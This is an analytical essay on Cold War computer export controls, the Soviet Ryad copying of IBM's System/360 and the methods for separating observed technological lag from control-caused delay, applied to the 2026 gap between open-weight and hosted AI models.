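# Cold War Technology Controls and What They Imply for the Gap Between Closed and Open AI Models

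## What technology controls try to do and how delay is measured

From 1949 until the end of the Cold War, the United States and its allies restricted sales of computers and other advanced technology to the Soviet Union and its partners. They wanted to keep Western technology out of Soviet weapons, or at least to delay Soviet engineers' access to it. CIA analysts estimated that the Soviet bloc's general-purpose computers were about seven years behind the West's in the mid-1970s. Measuring the effect of the controls means separating the delay they caused from the delay a centrally planned economy would have had anyway. The same problem now applies to the chips that American firms may not sell to China, and to the AI models that developers keep on their own servers.

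### Controls, licences and committees

An export control is a legal rule that requires government permission, called a licence, to send certain goods, software or knowledge abroad or share them with foreigners. In the United States in the 1980s, exporters had to find their product's category on a government Control List, apply to the Commerce Department if that category needed approval, and keep records of each shipment. *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, a 1987 review by the National Academies, the scientific bodies that advise the American government, reported that the rules filled more than 570 pages. The executive branch decided what went on the list, with little public comment and almost no court review, as the National Academies noted in 1991. About 90 percent of licence applications in the 1987 review were for sales to non-communist countries. Officials checked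 those too, because goods exported legally to a friendly country could then be sent on to a forbidden one, which is known as diversion.

A ban on selling computers is harder to draw up than a ban on selling tanks because computers are dual-use, meaning that they have both civilian and military uses. A machine that runs a factory's payroll can also help design a missile. One country's ban also does little if the buyer can get an equivalent machine from another, so the United States needed its allies to cooperate. In 1949 it helped set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan agreed on embargo lists against communist countries until 1994. CoCom never had the status of a treaty. Its successor since 1996, the Wassenaar Arrangement, also has a common control list, but it names no target countries,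 and each member decides its own sales. Its 42 members include Russia, and *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a study of CoCom's lessons for present policy on China, links Russia's membership to the trouble members have had updating the lists.

Merton's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who in 1958 described the aim of controls as a cut in the other side's military strength big enough to justify the costs, including any loss of strength at home. The National Academies panel gave a narrower purpose, which was to "prevent or delay" military improvements that the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, could make with Western technology. Controls rarely achieved prevention. Soviet buyers paid twice the market price or more for illegal goods, by intelligence estimates, but a determined and well-financed buyer usually got something in the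 end. Controls therefore mostly gain a government time, so it is natural to measure their effect in months or years.

### Lag and delay

The lag is the time between the leader's first product with a given ability and the follower's first equivalent. The delay is the part of that lag that exists because of the controls:

> delay = observed lag − lag that would have existed without controls

If a rival is seven years behind and would have been five years behind without the controls, the controls delayed it by two years. If it would have been seven years behind anyway, the delay is zero, however strict the controls were and however many smugglers the police caught.

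Analysts can establish the first term from catalogues and delivery records, but they cannot observe the second because it describes what would have happened without the controls. In the Soviet case, they also have no pre-embargo period for comparison, since the embargo began a year or two before the first commercial computers went on sale.

There is good reason to think the second term was large. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) attributed the Soviet lag mainly to domestic conditions. Factories put production quotas ahead of quality, design institutes had little contact with the plants, managers had no reason to risk anything new, and secrecy led teams to duplicate each other's work. According to Merton, the agency estimated a year later that Soviet chipmaking was eight to nine years behind and called export controls only "possibly" a factor.

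One purchase in the 1985 assessment comes close to an experiment. The Soviet Union bought from Japan a complete factory for plated-wire memory, a type of computer memory that stores data in a magnetic film on fine wires. The Japanese handed the plant over in Yerevan in December 1976, with enough documentation to build copies of it. Its rated capacity was 120 million bits a year. In the first 18 months it turned out fewer than eight million, under a twentieth of what it should have made, and the explanation was the poor quality of Soviet metals rather than the Japanese equipment. Here the buyers had the technology, the manuals and the machines, and they still didn't have the memory. (It was also a technology on its way out: the Japanese firm stopped making plated-wire memories the same year.)

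It is also hard to reconstruct what would have happened without controls because they affect both countries. Lost sales can reduce investment and innovation at home, as the National Academies panel pointed out, so the leader might have been further ahead without controls. Meanwhile, a buyer who cannot import may build up a domestic industry it would otherwise have neglected. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives the example of Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, which lost access to American technology and came back arguably stronger. In a case like that, the delay could even be negative in the long run.

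Causes also overlap. Suppose a plant needs both a banned machine and decent metal to produce anything, and has neither. Lifting the ban alone would change nothing, and neither would better metal alone. The subtraction then attributes zero delay to each, though together they account for the whole lag. A control can therefore look useless while the target's economy is badly run, then start to cause delay once the economy improves.

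Analysts therefore use comparisons to estimate what would have happened without controls. Western European computer firms faced no embargo and bought American technology freely, yet they had trouble competing with American corporations in their home markets, even with some government protection. This suggests that the Soviet Union would have lagged somewhat even without an embargo, and probably by more than Western Europe did, because Western Europe had market economies. Analysts can also compare controlled and uncontrolled technologies within the same country, but governments tend to control the technologies that are hardest to make, which would lag more anyway. Or they can compare the years before and after a change in the rules, but governments change rules for reasons such as a war or an invasion, and the leader's own pace may change in the same years.

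A 1985 study sponsored by the Defense Department shows how much an estimate depends on the choice of stand-in. From a sample of some 2,000 licence applications, most of them rejected, its experts picked out 79 in which the technology was militarily important and easy to copy. They estimated that approving these would have saved the Soviet Union between $6.6 billion and $13.3 billion over 13 years. The National Academies panel criticised the study because nobody had checked whether Soviet buyers could get the same technology elsewhere, or whether Soviet factories could have exploited it. The study also treated a refused licence as a successful denial, which becomes less realistic with every year that passes. For the second term of the formula, the experts had in effect assumed that the Soviet Union would absorb everything it bought, and Yerevan gives reason to doubt that. Their estimate is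 better read as an upper limit for those 79 cases.

The panel had its own evidence that Soviet agencies met only about a third of their yearly requirements for Western technology, so they did wait for some things. The panel said it was "not known" how long those waits delayed the deployment of weapons. The delay in getting a machine can differ from the delay in whatever the machine was needed for.

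### Two ways to measure a lag

The observed lag is the easier term to measure, but it isn't a single number either. The most common method compares dates. In 1985, CIA analysts looked for the first Soviet product that did the same job as each American product and compared the years of first delivery. This worked well because so many Soviet machines were copies. The Ryad computers, which the Soviet Union and its allies patterned on IBM's System/360 and System/370 mainframes, first reached customers seven to eight years after their IBM counterparts.

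The measured lag depends on which dates are compared. Computers were often delivered long after they were announced, so comparing an IBM delivery with a Soviet announcement makes the lag look shorter than it was. First delivery dates also leave out how many machines followed and how well they worked. When the CIA analysts accounted for quantity, quality and performance for the money, they estimated that ordinary Soviet users were about four years further behind than the delivery dates implied. Sometimes there is no Soviet date to compare. The first American commercial supercomputer was delivered in 1976, and the Soviet Union still had no equivalent by late 1984, so one could say only that the lag was at least eight years and still growing.

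The other method needs only one date. It compares the performance of the two sides' best products on the same day and converts the ratio into time:

> lag in years = log(R) ÷ log(g)

R is the leader's performance divided by the follower's, and g is the factor by which the leader's performance grows in a year. If g is constant, the leader's best product T years ago had 1/g^T of today's performance. The follower's best product now has 1/R of it. The follower is therefore T years behind when g^T = R, which gives T = log R / log g.

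In an invented example, the leader's computers are four times as fast as the follower's, and the leader's speed doubles every two years. Then g is about 1.41, and the lag is log 4 divided by log 1.41, or four years. Counting doublings gives the same answer, since fourfold is two doublings and each takes two years. If the leader's speed doubled every year, the same fourfold ratio would be a lag of only two years, so a ratio can't be converted into a lag without knowing how fast the leader is improving.

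This method helps when the follower designs its own machines and there are no closely matching products to compare. Its weakness is that the result depends on what is measured. The CIA analysts warned that operations per second, the obvious choice, is too simple a measure because a computer's usefulness depends on many other things, especially the job it is used for. The method also assumes steady growth, so if the leader improves in sudden jumps, the estimated delay will change from one month to the next.

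A seven-year lag matters less in shipbuilding than in software, so product generations can be a more useful unit than years for comparing slow and fast technologies. A generation is a family of products built on one basic design, which the maker later replaces with the next. IBM delivered System/360 and System/370 about six years apart, so a lag of seven to eight years was a little more than one generation. IBM was already delivering System/370 when the first Ryad copies of System/360 reached customers. CIA analysts had used the same unit when they judged Soviet computer design to be "at least a design generation" behind the American. Counting generations makes it possible to compare a lag of years in mainframes with a lag of months in AI, though the measure is somewhat vague because the maker decides what counts as a new generation.

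### Hosted models, open-weight models and the gap between them

An AI model like those behind chatbots is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Its developers set these numbers by training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts them using enormous quantities of text until the model's output is good. Anyone with the finished file and enough computing power can run the model.

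The developer of a hosted model, also called a closed model, keeps the model's parameters, or weights, and users can reach the model only through servers that belong to the developer or a cloud company. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights and run them. In *Open Language Models*, Lambert (2026) reserves the term "open source" for models whose developers also release the training data and code, but control depends on whether the weights can be downloaded. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, points out in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse, shut out a user or withdraw the model altogether. Once the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies.

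The open-closed gap is the number of months by which the best open-weight model trails the best publicly available hosted model. It is a lag in the sense above, and analysts measure it with the same two methods. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses dates, counting the days from when a public hosted model first reached a given score on a common index of tests to when the parameters of an open-weight model with the same score became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, was 64 days behind when it was released on November 4, 2026, and 93 days behind by December 3. A lag grows by a day every day until the follower's next product comes out, so a figure from a release day is always the most favourable one.

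Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gets around this by calculating the lag for every day of a period and taking the average. For January to late May 2026, the average was four months. The result also depends on what counts as "equivalent". Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up when the older hosted model is no longer clearly better, given the statistical uncertainty in the scores. If the open model's estimated score must be higher, the average lag is six months.

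The same group also reports a gap of 8 points on its index, which it compares to the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Those models came out more than eight months apart, in August 2025 and April 2026. Converting the points into time at OpenAI's pace therefore gives a gap about twice as long as the four months measured from dates. The loose test for catching up explains part of the difference between the two estimates, and the rest is probably because progress comes in jumps.

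Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) provides an example with a true ratio, because it compares models by the length of task they can complete. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and advocates open models, estimated that closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, and that their task length doubled every 5.5 months. It put the lag at about 4.4 months. The formula gives the same lag, since 1.74 is about 0.8 of a doubling and 0.8 times 5.5 is 4.4. This means closed models were at the open models' current level about 4.4 months ago. The time open models will need to reach the current closed level depends on their own speed. Mozilla has them doubling every 3.9 months, so they would need about three months.

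Measured in generations, the gap is small. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, a hosted model from the American company Anthropic, when Anthropic was already selling Fable 5.2. That put Kimi one release behind, roughly where Ryad stood against IBM if a software release is treated as equivalent to a new line of mainframes.

None of these figures is a delay. Calculating one requires an estimate of how far behind the open models would be without any controls, and the most obvious stand-in gives an implausible result. Kimi's developer, Moonshot AI, is Chinese and works under American chip controls. Amazon, which does not, released the best American open-weight model, Ergo, which was 177 days behind the hosted frontier on December 3 by Raschka's count. Using Ergo's lag as the lag without controls gives a delay of minus 84 days, which would mean that the chip controls had sped Moonshot up.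 The likelier explanation is that the strongest American developers keep their best models hosted, so Ergo is a poor guide to what Moonshot would have done with all the chips it wanted.

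## 1949–1969: the embargo begins and Moscow decides to copy IBM

*From CoCom to Dot-Com*, a history of the computing embargo, describes CoCom as an offshoot of the plan to rebuild Western Europe after the war. CoCom's founders were not thinking about computers, but by 1969 computers were among the goods its members guarded most closely. By then the Soviet government had also decided to base its computer industry on copies of an American design.

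### How CoCom worked

American, British and French officials discussed a joint embargo in the late 1940s, and by November 1949 they had agreed on a framework with several other European governments. The committee began work on January 1, 1950, with seven members, and grew to fifteen by the end of 1953. West Germany joined in 1950 and Japan in 1953. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, doubted in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979) that anybody had ever written the arrangement down. Members undertook to follow licensing rules that all of them had approved. Each government enforced the rules through its own laws, and the committee could not punish anyone. It worked in secret because publicity at home might have forced some members to leave.

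There was one list for weapons, one for nuclear materials and one for industrial goods. Most of the committee's work concerned the industrial list, which covered dual-use items such as jet engines and, later, computers. It had three levels:

| Level | What a member's firms could sell to a communist country |
|---|---|
| List I | Nothing, unless CoCom granted an exception |
| List II | Up to a fixed number or value; anything above that needed an exception |
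| List III | Any amount, but the exporting government had to monitor the use and report the sale |

A firm that wanted to sell a List I item applied to its own government, which put the case to the other members at a weekly meeting in Paris. Approval had to be unanimous, so any member could block another member's sale. American officials looked at the item's technical specifications, the buyer, the stated use, and whether the buyer could get the same thing outside CoCom. Availability outside CoCom often depended on Sweden and Switzerland, which made some of the listed goods but stayed out of CoCom to protect their neutrality. Both cooperated informally, though somewhat unpredictably.

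The European members gave up trade they needed. *Swimming with the coelacanth* (2024), a study of British export controls, points out that Britain wanted Soviet timber for housing and could pay for it with machinery. One explanation for the Europeans' consent is American money. In 1949 the United States gave Western Europe almost $6.3 billion in aid, while Western Europe's entire trade with Eastern Europe came to about $1.8 billion. The Battle Act of 1951 required the president to cut off aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the communist bloc, unless he found that ending the aid would harm American security. No president ever cut it off. American officials could instead agree to an exception in CoCom, which then gave the president grounds for continuing the aid. But money can't be the whole explanation, because by 1955 the trade was worth more than the aid, and CoCom lasted until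 1994.

### From 86 items to 285, and part of the way back

The Export Control Act of 1949 let the American president restrict exports of any goods, including technical data. Officials disagreed over whether to embargo only what Soviet forces could use directly or to try to hold back the whole economy behind those forces. *Minding the Gap* (Cappiello 2010), a thesis on export controls and Soviet technology policy in the 1960s, describes the early American approach as economic warfare of the broader kind. *Hard Then, Harder Now* finds that officials tended to argue for a broad embargo when they felt most threatened, as they did after the Korean War broke out.

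The number of embargoed items follows that pattern. Two political scientists, Cupitt and McIntyre, estimate from published national lists and interviews that CoCom embargoed 86 items in November 1949, 270 two years later and 285 in January 1952. Some had little obvious military value. Galeev and Sastry mention typewriters in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*. China faced tighter limits through a separate committee, ChinCom. According to Galeev and Sastry, ChinCom was meant to punish China for its part in the Korean War, while CoCom was meant for a long contest with another great power. The members dropped the extra restrictions on China in 1957.

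After the fighting in Korea stopped, European governments pressed for a shorter embargo list. It fell from 265 items in March 1954 to 170 that August, and to 118 by July 1958. It had grown to 161 by 1965 and was 156 in 1969. The number of items is a crude measure of the embargo's scope, since a computer and a metal alloy each count as one.

The United States kept its own control list, which was much longer than CoCom's. In 1968, according to Cappiello, it controlled about 1,300 categories that CoCom did not, and Eastern Europe could readily buy about 1,100 of them from America's allies. The American rules could hardly have delayed Eastern Europe's access to those goods.

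### Computers on the list, and computers in Moscow

By the mid-1960s CoCom members were judging computers by numerical limits. Under the 1967 rules, a computer needed an exception if its processing rate, calculated with a CoCom formula, or its data transfer rate exceeded a set limit. Only the smallest model in IBM's System/360 family was slow enough to pass. Each government could approve sales below the limits itself. The British thought these rules too strict. In 1968 they rejected an American proposal for tighter computer controls and told Washington that the control list was out of date and needed drastic pruning. By then IBM had sold machines from its older 1400 series to Bulgaria, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary.

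Soviet engineers could build fast computers on their own. Their best scientific machine, the BESM-6, which Sergei Lebedev's team designed in the mid-1960s, matched a large IBM computer in addition speed. *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), a secret assessment by the CIA's Office of Economic Research, reports that the BESM-6 took about 1.1 microseconds to add two numbers, compared with 1.3 microseconds for the IBM 360/65, one of the larger System/360 models.

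Soviet computing lagged in nearly everything else. Most Soviet computers were built for scientific calculation, but planners and factory managers needed machines that could handle names, orders and stock records. The most common Soviet machine for such work, the Minsk-32, did about 25,000 operations a second and broke down on average every 20 hours, while American machines ran for several hundred hours between failures. Soviet models were mostly incompatible with one another, so programs written for one were of little use on the next, and customers had to write much of their own software. Soviet factories also built few machines. They made 5,800 computers between 1966 and 1970, a total IBM could match in about five months at its 1967 rate of more than 1,200 installations a month from the System/360 line alone.

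### Washington refuses France a computer

The United States also withheld computers from France, an ally, outside the CoCom system. In 1964 Control Data, the American maker of the fastest scientific computers of the day, announced its 6000 series. The French atomic energy commission, which ran both civil nuclear research and weapons work, was interested. According to *Les supercalculateurs* (Mounier-Kuhn, 2013), the United States refused an export licence in May 1965.

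Washington refused the sale because of the French bomb. In 1963 President Kennedy had made American help conditional on France bringing its nuclear policy into line with American law and with NATO. A presidential directive of April 1964 then barred sales that would directly help a country develop strategic nuclear weapons outside NATO's command. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford* shows that Kissinger was still weighing that directive in the mid-1970s, when Control Data asked to sell the French weapons division an even larger machine. A commercial motive fits the refusal less well, although historians have found one behind American controls. According to *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, in Issues in Science and Technology, the United States has used them to keep its technological lead over allies as well as rivals. But in October 1966 the French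 finance minister, Michel Debré, and the American treasury secretary, Henry Fowler, agreed that the commission's civil side could buy the computer and its weapons division could not. A government trying to hold back French industry would have had no reason to distinguish between the two.

The civil side received its Control Data 6600 in October 1967, 29 months after the refusal. The refusal caused at most that much delay, since a machine licensed in 1965 would also have taken time to arrive.

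Meanwhile the French government had started its own computer programme, the Plan Calcul. An official report proposed it in July 1966, and by the end of the year there was a government office to run it and a new company, CII, to build the machines. This is the earliest case in this history of a refused sale followed by a domestic effort to replace American suppliers, but there are reasons to doubt that the refusal caused the effort. French ministers had been worrying about Bull, the country's main computer maker, since at least February 1964, more than a year before the refusal. CII was also meant to make medium-sized machines for business, with a top model at about the level of the middle of IBM's range. There was talk of a very large computer, the kind the weapons designers lacked, but Mounier-Kuhn calls that part of the plan very vague. *Plan Calcul* (2022), a study based on the programme's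 archives, places it within President de Gaulle's wider pursuit of national independence. The refusal probably made that case easier to argue in Paris, but it had little effect on what CII built.

The plan did not end French dependence on American machines. In 1969 France had 148 large computers of all makes, more than any other European country, and seven of them were from Control Data's 6000 series. The programme's founders had meant it to work like an ordinary industry, but the state ended up as its funder, entrepreneur and customer.

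The American refusal may also have helped the Soviet bloc. Hungary built the smallest of the bloc's Ryad computers from a licensed French design, which CIA analysts thought was possibly one of CII's. If they were right, a company that existed partly because of the refusal was soon helping the countries that CoCom was meant to hold back.

### Three ways to get a family of computers

The Soviet leadership faced a different choice from the French, since it already had its own designers and machines. *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer* (Goodman, 1979) argues that Soviet leaders came to see computers as a way to make the planned economy work better without reforming it. This required thousands of machines that could share programs, and in 1966 they decided to develop a family of compatible computers, so that a customer could start with a small model and move to a larger one without rewriting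 its programs.

Soviet officials could have asked their own engineers to design a compatible series of computers. Lebedev, who had led the work on the BESM-6, wanted the country to develop its own designs. But the first Soviet attempt at such a series, the Ural-10 of 1965, had a poor design and hardware faults, and factories made fewer than a thousand.

Soviet planners could instead have worked with a willing Western firm. Mikhail Sulim, a senior official for the radio industry, held talks in 1966 with Siemens of West Germany and the British company later known as ICL. A partner would have explained its designs as well as supplying the drawings, but its government would have needed CoCom's approval to export the larger machines.

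The third possibility was to copy IBM's System/360 without IBM's help. This was attractive because every model in the family carried out the same basic instructions on data in the same format, even though the circuits differed from model to model. Anyone who built a machine that obeyed those instructions could in principle run the many programs already written for IBM's computers. The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980) judged that the ready supply of software and design information was important, but that the wish to avoid risk was more important. IBM's design had sold, and other Western firms had already built successful products on it.

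The government moved towards copying in stages. Prime Minister Alexei Kosygin told the Party congress in 1966 that buying foreign licences could save hundreds of millions of roubles on research. On December 30, 1967, the Party and the Council of Ministers passed Resolution 1180/420, which ordered a compatible series of computers and accepted that it would need foreign equipment. The final decision to follow IBM apparently came only in 1969, according to the CIA. Sulim, who had warned that the System/360 was already obsolete, resigned the next year and later said that of the two possible paths, "we chose the wrong one."

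The East European governments reluctantly agreed in late 1968 to share the work. Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, Hungary and Poland already held licences for Western-style computers that would not be compatible with Ryad.

### What the copiers had to work with

Soviet bloc engineers obtained System/360s. Western governments approved the export of several to Eastern Europe, where Soviet specialists could inspect them, and agents probably obtained others along with documentation. Espionage and smuggling grew much more extensive in the 1970s. CIA analysts concluded that IBM's published and confidential technical documents helped the Ryad designers more than the machines did.

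IBM's early System/360s used circuits that combined separate tiny components in one package, whereas Ryad used integrated circuits, which put everything on one chip. Copying IBM's wiring was therefore pointless. IBM's microcode, the lowest layer of software, which turns each instruction into steps for the circuits, was also useless on circuits that ran at different speeds. The analysts suspected that Soviet engineers had tried it anyway on an early model, the ES-1020, and that this contributed to the failures of the first machines. The engineers could still use IBM's description of what each instruction had to do.

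The higher layers of software transferred better, but slowly. Western experts judged that the bloc took about as long to reproduce IBM's operating systems as IBM had taken to write them. The copies kept IBM's English commands, and some Soviet operators worked with a dictionary beside them.

Soviet planners had hoped to start series production of Ryad computers in 1970. In August 1973 the Office of Economic Research reported that the programme was in serious trouble and at least three years late. It thought Moscow had been counting on making 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975 and would probably make only a few hundred. The factory in Minsk that should have switched to Ryad was planning to triple its output of the old Minsk-32. The Minsk-32 cost 320,000 roubles, against an estimated 600,000 for a Ryad of about the same power, so buyers had good reason to prefer the older machine.

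The analysts mainly blamed conditions inside the Soviet Union, above all that nobody was in charge across the ministries and institutes involved. Components were also short. Building 3,000 of the simplest Ryads would have taken 50 to 60 million integrated circuits, but the whole country had made only 30 to 40 million in 1972, and the armed forces wanted many of those. The machines would also have needed 10,000 magnetic disk units, which the Soviet Union barely produced.

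The embargo was a lesser cause of the delay. It "hindered" Soviet efforts to buy machinery for making integrated circuits, although a good deal of American, British, French and Japanese equipment arrived anyway. The American government also refused to let a firm sell the Soviets nearly $50 million worth of plants for making magnetic tape and disk packs, which would have eased one of the worst shortages. That refusal was recent in 1973, so it can't explain the three years already lost, though it may have added to the delay afterwards.

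### Did the embargo lead Moscow to copy?

Cappiello argues that Western controls and Soviet policy shaped each other. West European governments had grown tired of the embargo, and in 1967 the United States let more low-performance computer technology go to Eastern Europe. Within months the Soviet government passed its resolution. In her account, Soviet leaders expected access to keep improving and let their own research decline. They then had to wait years for licences that a diplomatic crisis could stop, and the gap grew faster than either side had expected.

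Some evidence supports this. Kosygin wanted to buy licences, and the resolution provided for imports. Cappiello also cites the economist Kazimierz Poznanski, who found that Moscow brought its allies into the project partly so they could buy technology that the embargo kept from Soviet buyers.

But her main evidence that one decision caused the other is how quickly it followed, and other dates count against her case. In 1966, before the relaxation, East Germany began adapting the System/360 design and Soviet engineers tried to copy its instructions in a machine called the M-2000. Moscow made its final choice of IBM after August 1968, when Soviet troops occupied Czechoslovakia and American support for trade with the East fell sharply. If the hope of easier access had been driving the decision, Moscow would have had reason to reconsider it then.

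Moscow's internal reasons for copying IBM also seem sufficient to explain the decision without the embargo. The American company RCA and several Japanese firms built their own System/360-compatible machines with no embargo against them, as Goodman notes. They wanted IBM's customers and Moscow wanted IBM's software, but both wanted a design for which other people had already written the programs. It is also unclear whether Moscow would have bought finished computers instead if it could have. Dzherman Gvishiani, a deputy chairman of the State Committee for Science and Technology, told a press conference that his country was not interested simply in buying computers, even on credit. He may have said this out of pride, but it matches the programme's aims.

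The controls probably influenced how the copying went more than the decision to copy. A licensed partner could have shown Soviet factories how to make the parts, while the Ryad designers had to learn from IBM's documents and from machines they took apart. It is uncertain how much a partner would have helped, though, given what happened when Yerevan bought a complete Japanese factory.

Cappiello's other claim, that the decision crippled Soviet computing, is partly right. Funding for independent civilian designs dried up, and some of the best researchers left the field. But military computing had separate funding and kept its own designs, and civilian designers had not yet produced a successful family of compatible computers.

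Copying also guaranteed a minimum lag, because engineers cannot start copying a machine until someone else has designed it. The CIA's economists expected Soviet industry to widen the lag by freezing the Ryad design while IBM moved on. The controls explain this part of the lag only to the extent that they caused the decision to copy, and this evidence suggests they played a small part in that decision.

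## 1970–1985: sales by exception, espionage and smuggling

Soviet engineers who copied IBM's computers still needed Western machinery to make chips, and the armed forces wanted Western radar, missile and submarine technology. Soviet agencies obtained controlled technology in five ways. They bought it legally when CoCom granted an exception, stole it through spies, found manufacturers who would lie about their exports, hired middlemen to reroute goods sold to friendly countries, and shopped in countries that had never joined CoCom. According to the CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982), Soviet agencies tried to buy legally first. The State Committee for Science and Technology managed the scarce foreign currency for these purchases and turned to the intelligence services when it could not buy openly.

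### Exceptions and the ball-bearing grinders

As relations between the two blocs eased in the 1970s, a period known as détente, CoCom members began asking for thousands of exceptions a year. In the best-known American case, the Nixon administration let Bryant Grinder sell the Soviet Union machines for grinding ball bearings very precisely. *Hard Then, Harder Now* says these machines probably helped Soviet engineers improve the guidance of ballistic missiles. Unlike an exported computer, which provides only its own computing power, an exported grinder can produce bearings for years.

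Exceptions did not work equally well for every firm. *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident* (Wrubel 1989) describes how the Cyril Bath Company, an American firm, applied in 1976 to ship ten metal-forming presses to the Soviet Union. The US government refused because the presses could help the Soviet aircraft industry. It then learned that Soviet buyers could get presses from France, changed its mind and asked CoCom for an exception. CoCom refused because France had exported its presses without asking the committee and never admitted to it. Soviet factories still got presses, so the controls affected only which Western firm made the sale.

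### The Bucy report

Sales like these led the Pentagon to ask what it should be trying to protect. It gave the question to a Defense Science Board task force led by J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments. The board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report, drew on separate groups for airframes, jet engines, instruments and semiconductors. All four decided that knowing how to design and manufacture a product mattered most. Engineers who take a finished product apart can seldom tell how its maker built it, but engineers trained by the maker can build it themselves and then work on its successor. Even if a government stops selling a machine, it cannot take back what foreign engineers have learned.

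The task force ranked 17 ways of passing on technology by how much they taught the buyer. Turnkey factories, which a supplier builds and hands over ready to run, ranked highest, along with licences that came with extensive teaching. Trade exhibits, sales literature and products sold without operating and maintenance data ranked lowest. The main exception was what the task force called keystone equipment, a special machine that completes an otherwise ordinary production line. Even a few such machines could be very valuable.

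Bucy's task force also argued that if two countries were improving a technology step by step along the same path, the one behind would slowly catch up despite any controls, so officials could at most preserve a useful lead. If the United States had made a sudden jump, they should withhold everything that had made it possible. In practice, officials were reviewing more than 200 licence applications a day and spending most of their effort on routine product sales. The task force wanted them to drop controls on products without direct military importance and to judge other products by their capabilities, giving little weight to buyers' promises about their use.

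The task force's argument depended on the assumption that the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe had the people, supplies and supporting industries to put know-how to use. But the turnkey memory plant in Yerevan, which the Japanese handed over ten months after the report appeared, still failed. The task force was probably right that a factory learns little from samples, but it seems to have overestimated how much a good teacher could help a Soviet factory.

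Bucy's advice should have made American controls narrower, but it mostly widened them. The Defense Department drew up a Militarily Critical Technologies List, organised around 15 broad fields such as software, sensors and computer networking, and by the late 1980s the list ran to 800 pages. Officials could sort sales of computers by customer, separating hospitals from missile laboratories, but they could not do the same with knowledge of how to make computers, which serves both. Bucy's group had itself argued that even ordinary commercial computers raised the "cultural preparedness" of Soviet society to use advanced technology. The Defense Department was also slow to give up controls on products, and in the 1980s it still insisted on restricting personal computers sold in shops all over the world.

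### Farewell and the shopping lists

Much of what the West learned about the Soviet search for Western technology came from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer who had worked in Paris in the 1960s. In 1981, under the code name Farewell, he gave French intelligence a large collection of papers on how Moscow planned, paid for and carried out the search. The US Department of Defense published much of the content in *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985).

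The Military Industrial Commission, known by its Russian initials VPK, ran the search for Western technology. Its members were the heads of the main arms-making ministries, and its ordinary job was to keep weapons projects on schedule. Designers in 12 industries requested particular Western documents or machines, and some requests named the firm or even the person who had the item. The commission ranked the requests, often set a maximum price, and assigned each one to a collector, such as the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU), the trade ministry or an East European spy service. Every year the ministries reported what they had received and how much research it had saved them. In the late 1970s the commission set aside about half a billion roubles a year for these purchases, or roughly $1.4 billion.

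In the mid-1970s, the ministry that built the larger Soviet computers requested the technical documents of IBM's System/370 for the Ryad copies, and the KGB was assigned to obtain them. Another request, from the early 1980s, was for an American machine that tested memory chips. Soviet engineers obtained one, copied the design and saved several hundred man-years of work.

A separate programme, under the trade ministry and the intelligence services, bought machinery in bulk for production lines. Coordination was poor. Galeev and Sastry write that Soviet agencies often outbid one another, and that a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee all tried to get the same IBM computer.

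The Pentagon used the lists to argue against Bucy. Most requests were for hardware alone, so the Department of Defense concluded that protecting dual-use products was just as important as protecting know-how. Soviet factories had copied Intel's 8080A microprocessor so closely that they kept most of its part number, and had copied a whole family of chips from Bucy's own company. In 1987, however, the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* took a view closer to Bucy's. It found that the ability to copy dense chips depended more on the factory than on anything visible in the sample. American firms needed a lot of time to reproduce their own products in foreign subsidiaries, even with all the documents. The two positions are not far apart, because the 8080A was an early and fairly simple chip, and the Pentagon expected copying to get much harder as chips grew to hundreds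 of thousands of connections. The Pentagon's best example of a useful acquisition, the chip tester, was also the kind of keystone machine that Bucy wanted to control.

### Spies

William Bell, a radar specialist at the American defence contractor Hughes Aircraft, worked for Polish intelligence from 1978 to 1981. Polish intelligence gave Soviet designers access to his material on radars and missiles, which saved the designers tens of millions of roubles and about five years of work, according to a Department of Defense estimate. The Soviet Union often left such operations to its allies because Western companies were less wary of Poles or Czechs than of Russians, and Poles and Czechs could travel more freely in some countries.

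About 90 percent of the roughly 100,000 documents the collectors acquired each year were unclassified, including NASA reports on the space shuttle and papers from radar conferences. Soviet and East European intelligence services met 60 to 70 percent of the requests filled in the late 1970s, and their share was higher, about 90 percent, among those that Soviet officials thought most important for military research.

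The National Academies panel agreed that espionage was the most damaging route, but said export controls could do very little about it. Bell handed papers to a Polish agent outside the licensing system, so the losses he caused are not evidence that American licensing was too loose. The panel also complained that intelligence agencies had not clearly separated spying from smuggling and open purchase when they reported on the problem.

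### Middlemen

Richard Mueller, a West German who diverted goods for Soviet buyers, at one time had more than 75 companies in Austria, France, Switzerland, Britain, the United States and West Germany, many of them in name only. They ordered controlled goods as if for themselves and passed them on, while Mueller met his Soviet customers in Moscow, out of reach of Western police. Between 1978 and 1983 he delivered computers and chipmaking equipment worth at least tens of millions of dollars.

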